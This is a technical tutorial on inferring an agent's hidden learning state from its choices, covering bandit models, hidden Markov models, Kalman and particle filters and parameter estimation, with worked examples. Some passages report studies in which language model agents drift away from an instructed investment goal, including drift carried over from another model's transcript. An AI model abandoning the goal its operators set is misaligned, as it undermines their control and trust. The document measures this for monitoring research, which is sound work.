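# Tracking an agent's hidden learning state from its behavior

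## The tracking problem and its terms

An agent that learns from experience changes internally as it acts. A gambler who keeps losing at one slot machine comes to expect less of it, and a language model deep in a long conversation answers differently than it did at the start. An agent's *learning state* is the set of internal quantities that learning changes and that shape what the agent does next. These may be value estimates, beliefs or the weights of a policy, which is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. The learning state is hidden because only the agent's behavior is visible from outside. Tracking the state means estimating it from that behavior as it unfolds, and the *observer* is the person or system that does the estimating.

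### An agent with two options

The usual simple example is the two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two slot machines. Wilson and Collins (2019) use it throughout *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists who fit models to choices. In their version, one machine pays one unit with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The player makes 1,000 choices and starts out knowing neither probability.

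A common model of such a player has a part that learns and a part that chooses. The player holds a value estimate Q for each machine and, after every play, revises the estimate for the machine just played by the *delta rule*:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and r − Q is the prediction error, the gap between what came and what the player expected. The *learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The choice then follows the *softmax* rule, which picks machine k with probability

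P(k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

where the *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 the player chooses at random; as β grows, the player settles on whichever machine has the higher Q.

Suppose α is 0.2 and both estimates start at zero. The player tries the right-hand machine three times, winning the first two times and getting nothing the third. The machine's Q rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then falls to 0.288. With β = 5, the player has an 81 percent chance of picking that machine next, and with β = 1, only 57 percent. For two options, the formula reduces to a logistic function of β times the difference between the two Qs. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* uses that form and calls β "value sensitivity", which is arguably the better name.

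Researchers can swap out either the learning rule or the choice rule. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* combines two learning rules with a range of choice rules to form 21 candidate models for one four-armed task. The learning rules are the delta rule and a Bayesian learner that also tracks its own uncertainty.

An observer sees the player choose right three times and then left. The player's estimate for the right-hand machine may have dropped, or it may be unchanged and this was one of the 19 choices in 100 that softmax sends to the poorer machine anyway. One choice hardly distinguishes these explanations, so the observer has to pool many choices, even though the player's estimate keeps changing in the meantime.

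### What exactly has changed?

Suppose the player favors the right-hand machine for 300 trials and then starts to split its choices evenly. At least four things could explain this change.

The *state of the world* may have changed because the casino reset the machines and both now pay equally often. Or the machines may pay as before, and only the player's *belief* has changed because a run of bad luck lowered the Q of the better one. A belief is the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, which in this example consists of the two Qs. The *goal*, meaning the outcome the agent's choices are meant to achieve, may have changed instead. In the delta rule, the goal determines what counts as r. If the left-hand machine plays a tune that the player has come to like, r is no longer just money. Lastly, one of the slower *settings* may have changed. For example, a fall in β makes the choices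 more even while both Qs stay the same.

The learning state includes the agent's beliefs. It also includes goals and settings where learning changes them, which for some agents it never does. It excludes the state of the world, which the observer may well know better than the agent does. For example, an experimenter who programmed the machines knows the 0.2 and the 0.8 exactly but still has to work out Q.

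Work on language models has the same ambiguity. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio, instructed them either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and then gave them news and emails that pushed them toward the other goal. Their score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that serve the instructed goal, relative to an undisturbed baseline run, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent counts as 0.2. "Goal" here refers to a pattern in purchases, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the models.

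For *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with newer models. In one test, GPT-5-mini strayed from the profit goal under one wording of its instructions, but not when the wording spelled out that the whole budget, including stocks already in the portfolio, had to serve that goal. The model may simply have been unsure what the first wording required, which is a matter of belief. Menon and colleagues also allow that it may have read an ambiguous instruction in the direction it already preferred, which would produce the same score.

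From here on, *drift* means a lasting change in policy or goal, as opposed to chance variation in outputs. A player whose probability of going right stays at 0.81 will still go left three times in a row about seven times in 1,000 choices, without any drift. Drift can last without growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far a model's replies depart from the user's instructions over a conversation, and finds that the departure levels off and that simple reminders of the goal reduce it. Arike and colleagues added up investments over the whole evaluation, while Menon and colleagues switched to scoring the current portfolio, so an agent that strays and comes back returns to zero. Only the second type of score lets an observer distinguish a temporary departure from a lasting change.

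### The state-space model

Nearly every method in this field starts from the same two-part description. Write xₜ for the hidden state at step t, yₜ for the agent's output, and uₜ for what the agent learns from at that step, here its own choice and the reward that followed. A *state-space model* consists of two conditional distributions:

p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ), the *transition model*

p(yₜ | xₜ), the *observation model*

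For the bandit player, x holds four numbers: two Qs, α, and β. The delta rule is the transition model for the Qs. The observer must add an assumption about how α and β behave, for instance that they stay constant or drift slightly from trial to trial. Softmax is the observation model.

The description relies on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the new input, so x has to include everything from the past that still matters. Wilson and Collins describe players with a "choice kernel", a running record of how often they have recently picked each option, which makes them repeat choices regardless of the payoffs. For these players, x must include the kernel as well as the two Qs. Otherwise, the observer will mistake a habit of picking an option for a high learned value.

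When the hidden state can take only a limited number of discrete values, the state-space model is a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). The encyclopedia entry *Hidden Markov Models* (Visser, 2025) gives an example in which 93 children aged three to five had to sort cards by a new rule, say by shape after sorting by color. The model has two states, one in which the child still uses the old rule and is nearly always wrong, and one in which the child has switched and is nearly always right. The fitted probability of switching to the new rule between trials is 0.15, and the probability of switching back is negligible. Accuracy averaged over children rises slowly, which the model explains by individual children switching suddenly at different times.

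The mathematics of HMMs dates from the 1960s, and teaching software was an early use of this type of model to track a learner in real time. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, adapted a procedure that Richard Atkinson had published in 1972. Their tutor treated each programming rule as either learned or unlearned by the student, with no forgetting. After each step the student took, it updated the probability that the student had learned the relevant rule, allowing for lucky guesses and slips. It kept setting exercises until the probability for every rule in the section was at least 0.95. In 2003 Samejima, Doya and colleagues, in *Estimating Internal Variables and Parameters of a Learning Agent*, applied a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many simulated guesses, to an agent that learns from reward. A year later Anne Smith and colleagues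 published a state-space model of learning curves that assumes no learning rule. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation*, a later study of mice in a maze, gives a version of this model in which the learning state takes a random step on each trial, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ, and a logistic function converts it into the probability of a correct response. These early systems differ in how much theory of learning they build into the transition model, and later work has not settled how much to include.

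### Filtering, smoothing and offline fitting

An observer can use a state-space model for filtering, smoothing or offline fitting. *Filtering* estimates the present state from the observations so far, p(xₜ | y₁, …, yₜ). The term comes from engineering, where it covers methods for estimating a changing system from noisy measurements (Särkkä, 2014, *What are Bayesian filtering and smoothing?*). *Smoothing* estimates a past state using later observations as well, p(xₜ | y₁, …, y_T) for some T > t. *Offline fitting* looks for the fixed parameters θ that maximize the probability of the whole record, p(y₁, …, y_T | θ).

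In the earlier example, the player changes after trial 300. At trial 301, a filter has only one odd choice as evidence, so its estimate rightly changes little. By trial 350, a smoother can use the later choices to place the change near trial 300. The smoother's estimate is more accurate, but it comes too late for anyone who needed to act at trial 301.

Published learning curves often depend on hindsight. *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* dates learning to the trial at which the estimated chance of a correct response rises above guessing with 95 percent confidence and stays there for the rest of the experiment, so the criterion can't be applied until the experiment ends.

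Offline fitting hides change in another way. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had three language models play a two-armed bandit in runs of 100 trials and fitted one learning rate and one inverse temperature to each run. These values summarize the run, but if a model's learning rate had halved at trial 50, a single fitted rate could not show it. Many studies also fit α and β to a whole session and then run the delta rule forward to get a Q for every trial. The result looks like the output of a filter, but the Q for trial 10 depends on an α fitted to data that include trial 1,000.

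In practice, the tasks depend on one another. A filter with badly chosen parameters gives very inaccurate state estimates, and many procedures for choosing the parameters need smoothed states. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) make this point in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, which treats the skill of chess and football players as a hidden state that shows only in match results.

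### What the observer can see

How hard the problem is depends a good deal on access. From least to most, an observer may have:

1. The agent's actions alone: left, right, right.
2. The inputs as well, meaning whatever the agent saw before it acted. For a language model this is the prompt.
3. The rewards as well, so that the observer knows which plays paid.
4. The output probabilities as well: the 0.81 behind the choice, in addition to the choice.

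Seeing the rewards helps the observer more than it might seem. If the observer sees every choice and payoff and knows α and the starting values, the delta rule gives both Qs exactly, so any uncertainty about them comes from the settings and the starting values. Without the rewards, the observer has to consider every sequence of payoffs that might have produced the choices. In the bandit that Wang and colleagues gave to language models, the prompt lists every earlier choice and the coins it brought, so inputs and rewards arrive together. But when a developer trains a model by reinforcement, the reward goes to the procedure that updates the weights and may never appear in any text.

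From the output probability of 0.81 alone, an observer can calculate that β(Q_right − Q_left) is about 1.45. Learning as much from choices would take many draws from the same state. Even 100 draws leave a standard error of about four percentage points, and a human player does not stay in the same state for that long. An observer can come close with a language model by running it repeatedly from an identical context. But the probability gives only the product of β and the difference in value, so the observer still can't tell whether the player has a high β and a small difference in value or the reverse.

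*Activations*, the numbers that a network's units compute between input and output, are a different kind of evidence from the four levels above, which all concern what goes into the agent and what comes out. An observer who has access to activations can look for a value estimate directly, provided there is some way to recognize it. Neuroscientists have tended to start from behavior instead. As Wilson and Collins describe, they first compute hidden values from behavior and then search brain recordings for signals that match.

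### Where a language model's learning state can change

A person or a monkey learns in one brain, and the learning mostly stays there, but a language model can change in two places, its weights and its prompt. *In-context learning* is a change in behavior that comes from the text in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) defines it by the absence of gradient updates and fine-tuning, the usual ways of altering weights. In Wang and colleagues' bandit task, the weights are the same at trial 1 and trial 100, and only the list of past results in the prompt differs.

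This kind of learning state disappears when the context is removed. It can also pass from one model to another. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, run the stock portfolio for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal. They then gave the transcript to newer models. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash had kept to the goal when they ran the portfolio from the start, but when they continued from the older model's transcript, they generally carried the drift further, even though their weights had not changed.

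*Continual training* means further updates to a model's weights after its first training or release. Its effects carry over into every later conversation. In bandit terms, new weights can change the values a model starts from, how fast it learns from a context, and how strictly it acts on what it has learned. Two versions of a model may therefore give the same first answer but different answers by the twentieth exchange. A context grows with each exchange, while weights change at an update, which the developer may or may not announce. If an observer compares a model's answers from January and June without holding the context fixed, a difference could come from either the weights or the context.

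## How a filter revises its estimate after each action

A single action reveals little about an agent's hidden state, so a filter keeps a probability for every state the agent might be in and revises all of these probabilities each time the agent acts. Each revision has two steps, both of which follow from elementary probability.

### Predict and update

Write y₁:ₜ for the outputs from step 1 to step t. Suppose the observer already has p(xₜ₋₁ | y₁:ₜ₋₁), the probability of each hidden state at the previous step given all outputs up to then. By the time of the next action the state may have changed, and the *predict* step adds up every way this could have happened:

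p(xₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) p(xₜ₋₁ | y₁:ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all values of xₜ₋₁, and for a continuous state it becomes an integral. The formula is short because the Markov assumption lets the observer ignore everything before xₜ₋₁.

Then the agent produces yₜ. Bayes' rule takes the probability of a hypothesis before the new data, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and divides by the overall probability of the data. With xₜ as the hypothesis and yₜ as the data, this is the *update* step:

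p(xₜ | y₁:ₜ) = p(yₜ | xₜ) p(xₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁)

The observation model gives p(yₜ | xₜ). The denominator sums the numerator over all states and equals the probability the observer assigned to this action before seeing it.

The filter starts its next predict step from the updated distribution. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) point out in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* that this distribution holds all the relevant information about future states and outputs. An observer who only wants to follow the agent can therefore discard the earlier record.

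### An old policy and a new one

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, picking B with probability 0.1 under its old policy and 0.7 under a new one. An observer initially assigns a probability of 0.05 to the agent being on the new policy. The observer also assumes that an agent on the old policy switches to the new one with probability 0.02 at each step and never switches back.

The agent plays B. The predict step first raises the probability of the new policy to 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.069. The update step then compares 0.7 × 0.069 = 0.0483 for the new policy with 0.1 × 0.931 = 0.0931 for the old one. The new policy's share of the total is 0.0483 / 0.1414, or about 0.34. Two more B's and then two A's give:

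| Action | New policy, after predict | New policy, after update |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.069 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.355 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.798 | 0.97 |
| A | 0.966 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.906 | 0.76 |

The updates are easier to follow as odds, the probability of the new policy divided by that of the old. Each B multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each A divides them by 0.9/0.3 = 3. An A is weaker evidence for the old policy than a B is for the new one, so a single A after three B's lowers the probability of the new policy only from 0.97 to 0.90. If the agent kept playing A, that probability would settle at about 0.01 rather than zero, because each predict step allows for the chance that the agent has just switched.

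These figures depend on the assumptions as well as the actions. An observer who starts with no suspicion and puts the chance of a switch at 0.001 per step reaches only 0.29 after the same three B's. The threshold for acting on the probability is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

### The forward recursion for hidden Markov models

The calculation above is the *forward recursion* for an HMM with two states. With n states, the observer needs a starting probability for each state, a table of n × n transition probabilities, and the probability of each action in each state. At every step the recursion does the following:

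1. For each state, multiply the previous probability of every state by the chance of moving from there to here, and add up the products.
2. Multiply each sum by the probability of the observed action in that state.
3. Add up the n results, store the total, and divide each result by it.

Each step takes about n² multiplications and outputs a list of n probabilities. The product of the stored totals is the probability of the whole record under the model, which offline fitting maximizes. For the three B's, the totals are 0.141, 0.313 and 0.579, and their product is about 0.026. Under a model in which the agent always keeps to the old policy, the same record has a probability of 0.001.

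The recursion is exact, but it becomes impractical when there are too many states. The bandit player's state consists of four continuous quantities. If the observer represents each with 50 values, there are 6.25 million combinations, and a full transition table has about 39 trillion entries. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) states that exact filtering is possible for essentially only two classes of model, those with finitely many states and those that are entirely linear and Gaussian.

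### The Kalman filter, and why choices break it

The Kalman filter handles the linear Gaussian class. In the simplest case the hidden state is one number that takes a random step each time, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ, and the observer sees it with noise, yₜ = xₜ + vₜ. The step has variance W and the noise has variance R, and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The filter then only has to store a mean m and a variance P:

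1. Predict: m stays as it is, and P rises to P + W.
2. Compute the gain, K = P / (P + R).
3. Update: m becomes m + K(y − m), and P becomes (1 − K)P.

Suppose the mean is 0 and the variance after the predict step is 1, the noise variance is 3, and the observer sees y = 2. The gain is 0.25, so the mean moves to 0.5 and the variance falls to 0.75. The update has the same form as the delta rule, with the gain in place of the learning rate, but the gain changes from step to step. It is high while the observer is unsure and falls as evidence accumulates. For a state with several components, the mean m becomes a vector and the variance P becomes a matrix. The computation per step grows roughly with the cube of the number of components, but is still very small for a model with four.

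*A Closed-Form Filter for Binary Time Series* (Fasano, Rebaudo and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent's choice between A and B using a hidden utility z, which equals the agent's hidden state plus Gaussian noise. The agent picks B when z is above zero. If the observer could see z, the Kalman filter would apply directly, but the observer sees only its sign. Updating the estimate therefore means multiplying a Gaussian by the probability of that sign. The result is not Gaussian, so a mean and a variance no longer fully describe it.

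A common answer is to replace the true distribution after each update with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Take the random-walk model of mice in a maze, where p is the probability of a correct response. After a response y, coded 1 if correct and 0 if not, the new mean solves

m_new = m + P(y − p), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m_new))

and the new variance is 1 / (1/P + p(1 − p)). Since m_new is on both sides, a computer finds it by a few rounds of trial and correction.

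The Gaussian approximation is more accurate when the observer already knows more about the state. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation* gives the initial state a mean of 0, because a mouse that has never seen the maze is right half the time, and a variance of 1. If the first response is correct and we ignore the small step variance, the Gaussian is centered at 0.40, while the exact mean is 0.41. With a starting variance of 25, the center is 2.3 and the exact mean is about 3.8. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so when the evidence supports two distant states, it must either center on one or spread across both and the unlikely states between them.

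The two standard Kalman filters for nonlinear models are the extended and the unscented. Both are approximations, and Fasano and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that such approximations can make the inference unreliable. They also prove that their binary model has an exact filter, because the distribution of the state belongs to a known family, the unified skew-normal, whose parameters the observer can update by formula. One part of this distribution gains a dimension with every binary observation, so computing anything from the exact formulas becomes slow as the record grows. For long records, Fasano and colleagues use particles.

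### The bootstrap particle filter

A *particle filter* represents the distribution by many weighted guesses, called particles. For the bandit player, each particle is a complete simulated player with its own Qs and settings. The simplest version is the *bootstrap filter*, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith published in 1993, and researchers first used such filters to track moving targets. The observer supplies the number of particles N, a way to draw starting states, a way to simulate the transition model, and a formula for the observation model. In pseudocode:

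```
draw x[1], ..., x[N] from the starting distribution
set every weight w[i] = 1/N
for each action y:
    for i = 1 to N:
        x[i] = random draw from the transition model, given x[i]
        w[i] = w[i] * p(y | x[i])
    total = sum of all w[i]
    divide every w[i] by total
    report the weighted average of the particles
    ESS = 1 / (sum of all w[i] squared)
    if ESS < N/2:
        draw N particles with replacement, using w as probabilities
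        set every weight w[i] = 1/N
```

The amount of computation at each step is proportional to N. The filter needs a formula for the probability of an action but not for the transition, so the observer can use any learning rule that a computer can run.

The random draw is the predict step and the multiplication is the update step. Statisticians call w an *importance weight*. It corrects for drawing the particles from the predicted distribution when the observer wants the distribution after the action. As in the forward recursion, the product of the totals estimates the probability of the whole record.

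Suppose we track the two-policy example with 1,000 particles, 50 of which start on the new policy. After the predict step, about 69 are on the new policy. The agent plays B, so each of these gets a weight proportional to 0.7, and each of the other 931 gets a weight proportional to 0.1. The new policy's share of the total weight is 0.34, as before.

The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how evenly the weight is spread across the particles. It equals N, the number of particles, when all weights are the same, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is about 464, less than half of 1,000, so the filter resamples. About 342 of the new particles will follow the new policy, many of them copies of the same few. Without resampling, a few particles would soon have nearly all the weight, and most of the computation would go to guesses that fit the recorded actions poorly.

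Resampling adds noise to the present estimate because it replaces exact weights with random counts, so the pseudocode reports its average before resampling. Fearnhead and Künsch describe a balanced scheme that keeps this noise small. Under this scheme, a particle that should get 2.3 copies on average always gets either two or three. They resample at every step, while Kantas and colleagues note that it may be more efficient to wait until the weights have become uneven. A common threshold is an effective sample size of half of N.

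The typical error shrinks with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many particles make it ten times smaller. Whether the error stays small over a long record depends on *exponential forgetting*, the property that two filters with different starting points and the same observations soon agree. Kantas and colleagues report that, with this property, the error for recent states stays below a fixed bound however long the record gets.

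### Collapse and lost histories

Particle filters fail badly when each output carries a lot of information. If an output has d components, the logarithm of a particle's weight is roughly a sum of d terms, so its spread across particles grows like √d. Suppose the spread is exactly √d and there are 1,000 particles. With one component, the largest weight is typically 1.3 times the second largest. With 100 components, it is about 15 times as large, so one particle's guess dominates the estimate.

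Adding particles helps surprisingly little in high dimensions. In *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008), Bengtsson, Bickel and Li proved that the largest weight converges to one if the number of particles grows more slowly than exponentially in the cube root of the dimension. In *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008), they showed that for Gaussian models the number of particles has to grow exponentially in the dimension itself.

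This matters less for an agent that makes one binary choice at a time. In the two-policy example, no single action can change the ratio of two particles' weights by more than a factor of seven. But the probability of a long text is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so a filter that scores whole texts can collapse after a single output.

Several methods partly address the problem of running out of distinct particles. The auxiliary particle filter uses the new output before resampling to favor the particles most consistent with it. If part of the state is linear and Gaussian once the rest is known, the observer can track that part with a Kalman filter and use particles only for the rest. The ensemble Kalman filter, which geophysicists developed, shifts every particle toward the output instead of weighting it, so it never runs out of distinct particles, but its estimates are generally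 biased.

Resampling also degrades the filter's estimates of past states. Each particle has an ancestor at every earlier step, and each round of resampling leaves some ancestors without descendants. Eventually all N particles descend from a single particle at step s, so the stored paths contain only one value for the state at that step. Fearnhead and Künsch cite a proof that this happens after a number of steps of order N log N. The estimate of the present state can still be good, but an observer who wants to know when an agent switched policy can't reliably tell from the stored paths.

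The usual fix is to save the particles from every step and then work backward, reweighting each step's particles by how well they lead to the later states. Drawing N complete histories this way takes on the order of N² operations per step. Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, note that such reconstruction can require a lot of computation, and instead train a neural network on simulated agents to do it. Their network processes the record in both directions, so it is a smoother and would not work for tracking an agent live.

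### When the model rules out what happened

More computing power cannot correct a wrong transition model. If an observer gives the new policy a starting probability of zero and a switching probability of zero, its estimated probability stays at zero even after a thousand B's, because every update multiplies the likelihood of the observed action by zero.

Milder versions of this mistake are easier to overlook. The model in the example allows a switch to the new policy but no return. Suppose the agent follows the new policy for 50 steps and then goes back to the old one. By then the odds for the new policy are so high that the filter needs about 65 more actions, on average, to bring them back to even. Even then its conclusion is wrong, because the model only allows the explanation that the agent never switched. If the observer had included a 0.02 chance of switching back, four A's in a row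 would have brought the probability of the new policy below one half.

The same problem arises when the true state is missing from the list. An agent that starts to play B half the time follows neither policy, but its actions still favor the new one, multiplying its odds by about 1.5 per step on average. The probability of the new policy will approach one, even though its prediction of 70 percent B's is wrong. The filtered probabilities alone don't reveal this error, but the stored totals can help an observer notice it by comparing the predicted probability of each action with how often the agent takes it.

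### Settings that never change

So far the observer has known all the model's fixed parameters, but in practice the agent's learning rate α is unknown. The obvious solution is to treat α as part of the hidden state. Each particle then has its own α, and particles whose α better predicts the agent's choices receive more weight.

This fails for a particle filter because of resampling. A particle's α never changes, so the filter can only use the values it drew at the start, and each resampling copies some and deletes others. Even if all the weights were equal, simple random resampling would reduce 1,000 distinct values to about 632 after one round and about 158 after ten. Unequal weights speed up the loss. Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011), in *SMC^2*, tried the plain method with 100,000 particles on 1,000 simulated daily returns of a financial asset. By about day 700, only one of the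 100,000 starting values was left.

Hidden quantities that change at random are safer because copies of the same particle move apart again at the next predict step. Reward learners are harder to handle because the delta rule has no randomness, so two copies of a simulated player stay identical unless the observer adds noise.

The oldest fix is to add that noise to the parameter, so that α takes a small random step on every trial. This keeps the values distinct, but it also changes the model, and older evidence about α gradually counts for less. Over 1,000 trials, steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 add up to a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly a third of the range that α can take. Kantas and colleagues say that noise that shrinks over time is useful in some applications, but that the bias is hard to quantify and the noise needs a lot of tuning.

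The *Liu-West filter*, from 2001, corrects for the extra spread. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation* (2015) presents it as a modification of the artificial-noise method. Suppose the particles' values of the unknown parameter θ have mean θ̄ and variance V. The filter first moves each value toward the mean, to aθ + (1 − a)θ̄, which reduces the variance to a²V. It then adds Gaussian noise with variance h²V, where a² + h² = 1, so the total variance returns to V. Usually a is about 0.995, so each value moves about half a percent of the way to the mean.

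The method takes little computation, and *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* (2016) notes that it can handle any class of state-space model. But keeping the mean and variance does not preserve the shape of the distribution. If the particles' values form two clusters, repeated shrinking pulls the clusters together. On the simulated returns, Chopin and colleagues gave the Liu-West filter 200,000 particles and found a significant bias about 100 days after a large jump in volatility. A later comparison on epidemic models, *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025), used 20,000 particles. The filter consistently overestimated the recovery rate, and its uncertainty bands were wider and less stable than those of the competing method. The size of the bias may well differ for a learning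 agent's α and β, but the method does not guarantee that it is small.

*SMC²* removes the bias by using two layers of particles. The outer layer holds N values of the unknown parameter, and each of them has its own particle filter with M guesses about the changing state. After each action:

1. Every inner filter takes one ordinary step and estimates how probable the action was under its parameter value.
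2. The outer weights are multiplied by these estimates.
3. If the effective sample size of the outer layer gets too low, the algorithm resamples the parameter values and proposes a new value near each one. It runs a fresh inner filter for every proposal from the first action to the present, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that leaves the correct distribution unchanged.

The last step creates new parameter values without changing the model. It also requires going back through the whole record, so the total computation grows with the square of the record's length. For this reason, Chopin and colleagues call their method sequential but not "on-line". Their test used 1,000 parameter values, each with 100 inner particles at first, and the algorithm increased the number of particles as needed. A run took between 1.5 and 7 hours on one processor of a 2008 desktop computer.

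Crisan and Míguez (2013), in *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models*, keep the two layers but never reprocess earlier data. Their *nested particle filter* makes a small random change, called jitter, to each parameter value and then continues with the existing inner filter. That inner filter was run with the old value, so the method works only if a small change in the parameter makes a small change in the estimated state. In return, every step takes the same amount of computation, on the order of N × M. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, use a filter with this two-layer structure to track a simulated agent with limited memory.

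The nested filter is less accurate, because its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the total number of particles, even when the observer divides them between the layers in the best way. Halving the error takes 16 times as many particles, compared with four times for SMC². For a session of a few hundred choices, SMC² is therefore often practical and the better option. Crisan and Míguez tested their nested filter on a chaotic system over about 40,000 steps, where they judged SMC² impractical.

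Jitter also lets the parameter values follow a change that the model does not include, such as a learning rate that suddenly halves. Crisan and Míguez point out that too little jitter makes large changes hard to track, while too much slows the filter's convergence. An observer who thinks that α may change can instead add random steps in α to the transition model. The noise is then an assumption about the agent, and the observer can compare step sizes by how well each predicts the agent's next action.

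## Tracking value estimates and learning rates

The bandit player's hidden state consists of only two value estimates and two settings, so a particle filter can track it. Samejima and colleagues tested such a filter in 2003, first on simulated players and then on monkeys. Their filter is still a benchmark for newer methods of tracking reward learners.

### How choices reveal a learning rate

Their particles hold the two settings as log α and log β. On every trial, the delta rule moves the value of the option that the real player chose, and the settings take a small random step:

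log αₜ₊₁ = log αₜ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution

and the same for β. Softmax then weights the particles by the player's next choice. Working with logarithms keeps both settings positive and makes the steps proportional to their size.

Suppose two particles both have β = 1 and a value of 2 for each option, but their learning rates are 0.05 and 0.5. The player picks the right-hand option and receives 5 units. The value of that option rises to 2.15 in the slow particle and 3.5 in the fast one, so the predicted probability of going right again is 54 percent under the slow particle and 82 percent under the fast one. If the player goes left instead, the slow particle's weight grows by a factor of 2.5 relative to the fast one's. A choice therefore helps estimate the learning rate α only when slow and fast learners would have reached different values by then.

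Samejima and colleagues set the standard deviation of the random steps to 0.05 for log α and 0.005 for log β. Over 1,000 trials, these steps typically change α by a factor of about five and β by 17 percent.

### Simulated players with constant settings

The simulated task ran for 1,000 trials in blocks of 100. In each block, the two options' win probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 each, and a win was worth 5 units. The player had α = 0.05 and β = 1. With 1,000 particles, the filter's average estimates of all four quantities agreed well with the true values after about 200 observations.

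Part of that delay probably comes from the starting guesses. Samejima and colleagues centered log α at zero with a variance of 3, so half of the particles began with a learning rate above 1, which makes the delta rule overshoot the reward. The true log α was 1.7 standard deviations below that center.

They then simulated players with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and inverse temperatures from 0.5 to 4. The estimates were again close to the truth except for the slowest learners. At α = 0.01, the filter tended to overestimate the learning rate and underestimate the inverse temperature, so these players appeared to learn faster than they did and to act less consistently on what they had learned. Such a slow learner's choices depend mostly on the product of the two parameters, so an error in one can offset an error in the other.

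In all of these simulations, the players' α and β stayed constant. The results show that the filter can find unknown values of these settings, but they don't test whether it can follow changes in them.

### What the monkeys' choices showed

The monkeys turned a lever left or right for a reward whose probability on each side changed from block to block. Samejima and colleagues compared two models on 74 sessions. Their filter predicted each choice from the choices and rewards before it. The other model was a delta-rule learner with one learning rate α and one inverse temperature β for the whole session, chosen to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The filter gave the monkeys' choices a significantly higher probability (p < 0.0001), and the researchers concluded that it had tracked changes in the learning rate and the inverse temperature.

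This was a fairly demanding comparison, because the fixed model was scored on the same choices it was fitted to. If the filter's settings could not move, each particle would be a player with fixed settings, and the filter's probability for the whole session would be a weighted average of the probabilities under those players. That average could not exceed the probability under the best such player, which was the comparison model. The filter's advantage over a whole session must therefore come from its moving settings, or perhaps from using different starting values. This is good evidence against a delta-rule player with constant settings, but it doesn't show which part of that model is wrong.

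One candidate is forgetting. In the delta rule, the value of an option stays the same while the player ignores it, but a real animal's estimate may fade. Suppose a monkey with a learning rate α = 0.2 and an inverse temperature β = 1 valued both sides at 4, then went right 25 times in a row. The right side kept its value of 4 for the first 20 turns, then paid nothing for five, which lowered its value to 1.3. Without forgetting, the monkey would go left next with a probability of 94 percent. If the value of the ignored side fades by a fifth per trial, the left side is now worth almost nothing and the probability is 21 percent. A filter that leaves out forgetting cannot bring the probability below 50 percent by changing α over those five turns. It gets closest with a learning rate near zero or a very low inverse temperature, so it would report that one of them had dropped when neither had.

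Forgetting of this kind matters in human data. *Excessive Flexibility?* (Katahira, 2025) compared learning models with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from trial to trial and assumes no particular learning rule. In data from 143 people, a delta rule with constant settings for each person predicted choices significantly worse than the network did. When the model also included forgetting or a lasting influence of past choices, it predicted about as well as the network or better, still with constant settings. Adding a drifting learning rate to the plain delta rule instead might well have improved its predictions too, and the improvement would have looked like evidence of drift.

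The filter's assumptions also affect which setting appears to change. For the monkeys, Samejima and colleagues reduced the random steps in log β to 0.001 and left those in log α at 0.05. Over a session of 700 trials, this lets α change by a factor of nearly four but β by less than 3 percent. The filter could still revise a poor initial estimate of β, but if a monkey had become more erratic halfway through the session, the filter would have had to account for most of the change by adjusting α. Running the filter with the step sizes swapped would have tested this.

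It would also help to know how much of the behavior either model explained. In the example the paper plots, the best fixed settings reach an average log likelihood of about −0.66 per choice, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.52 for the action taken, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. With so much behavior unexplained, many additions to the model could improve its predictions a little.

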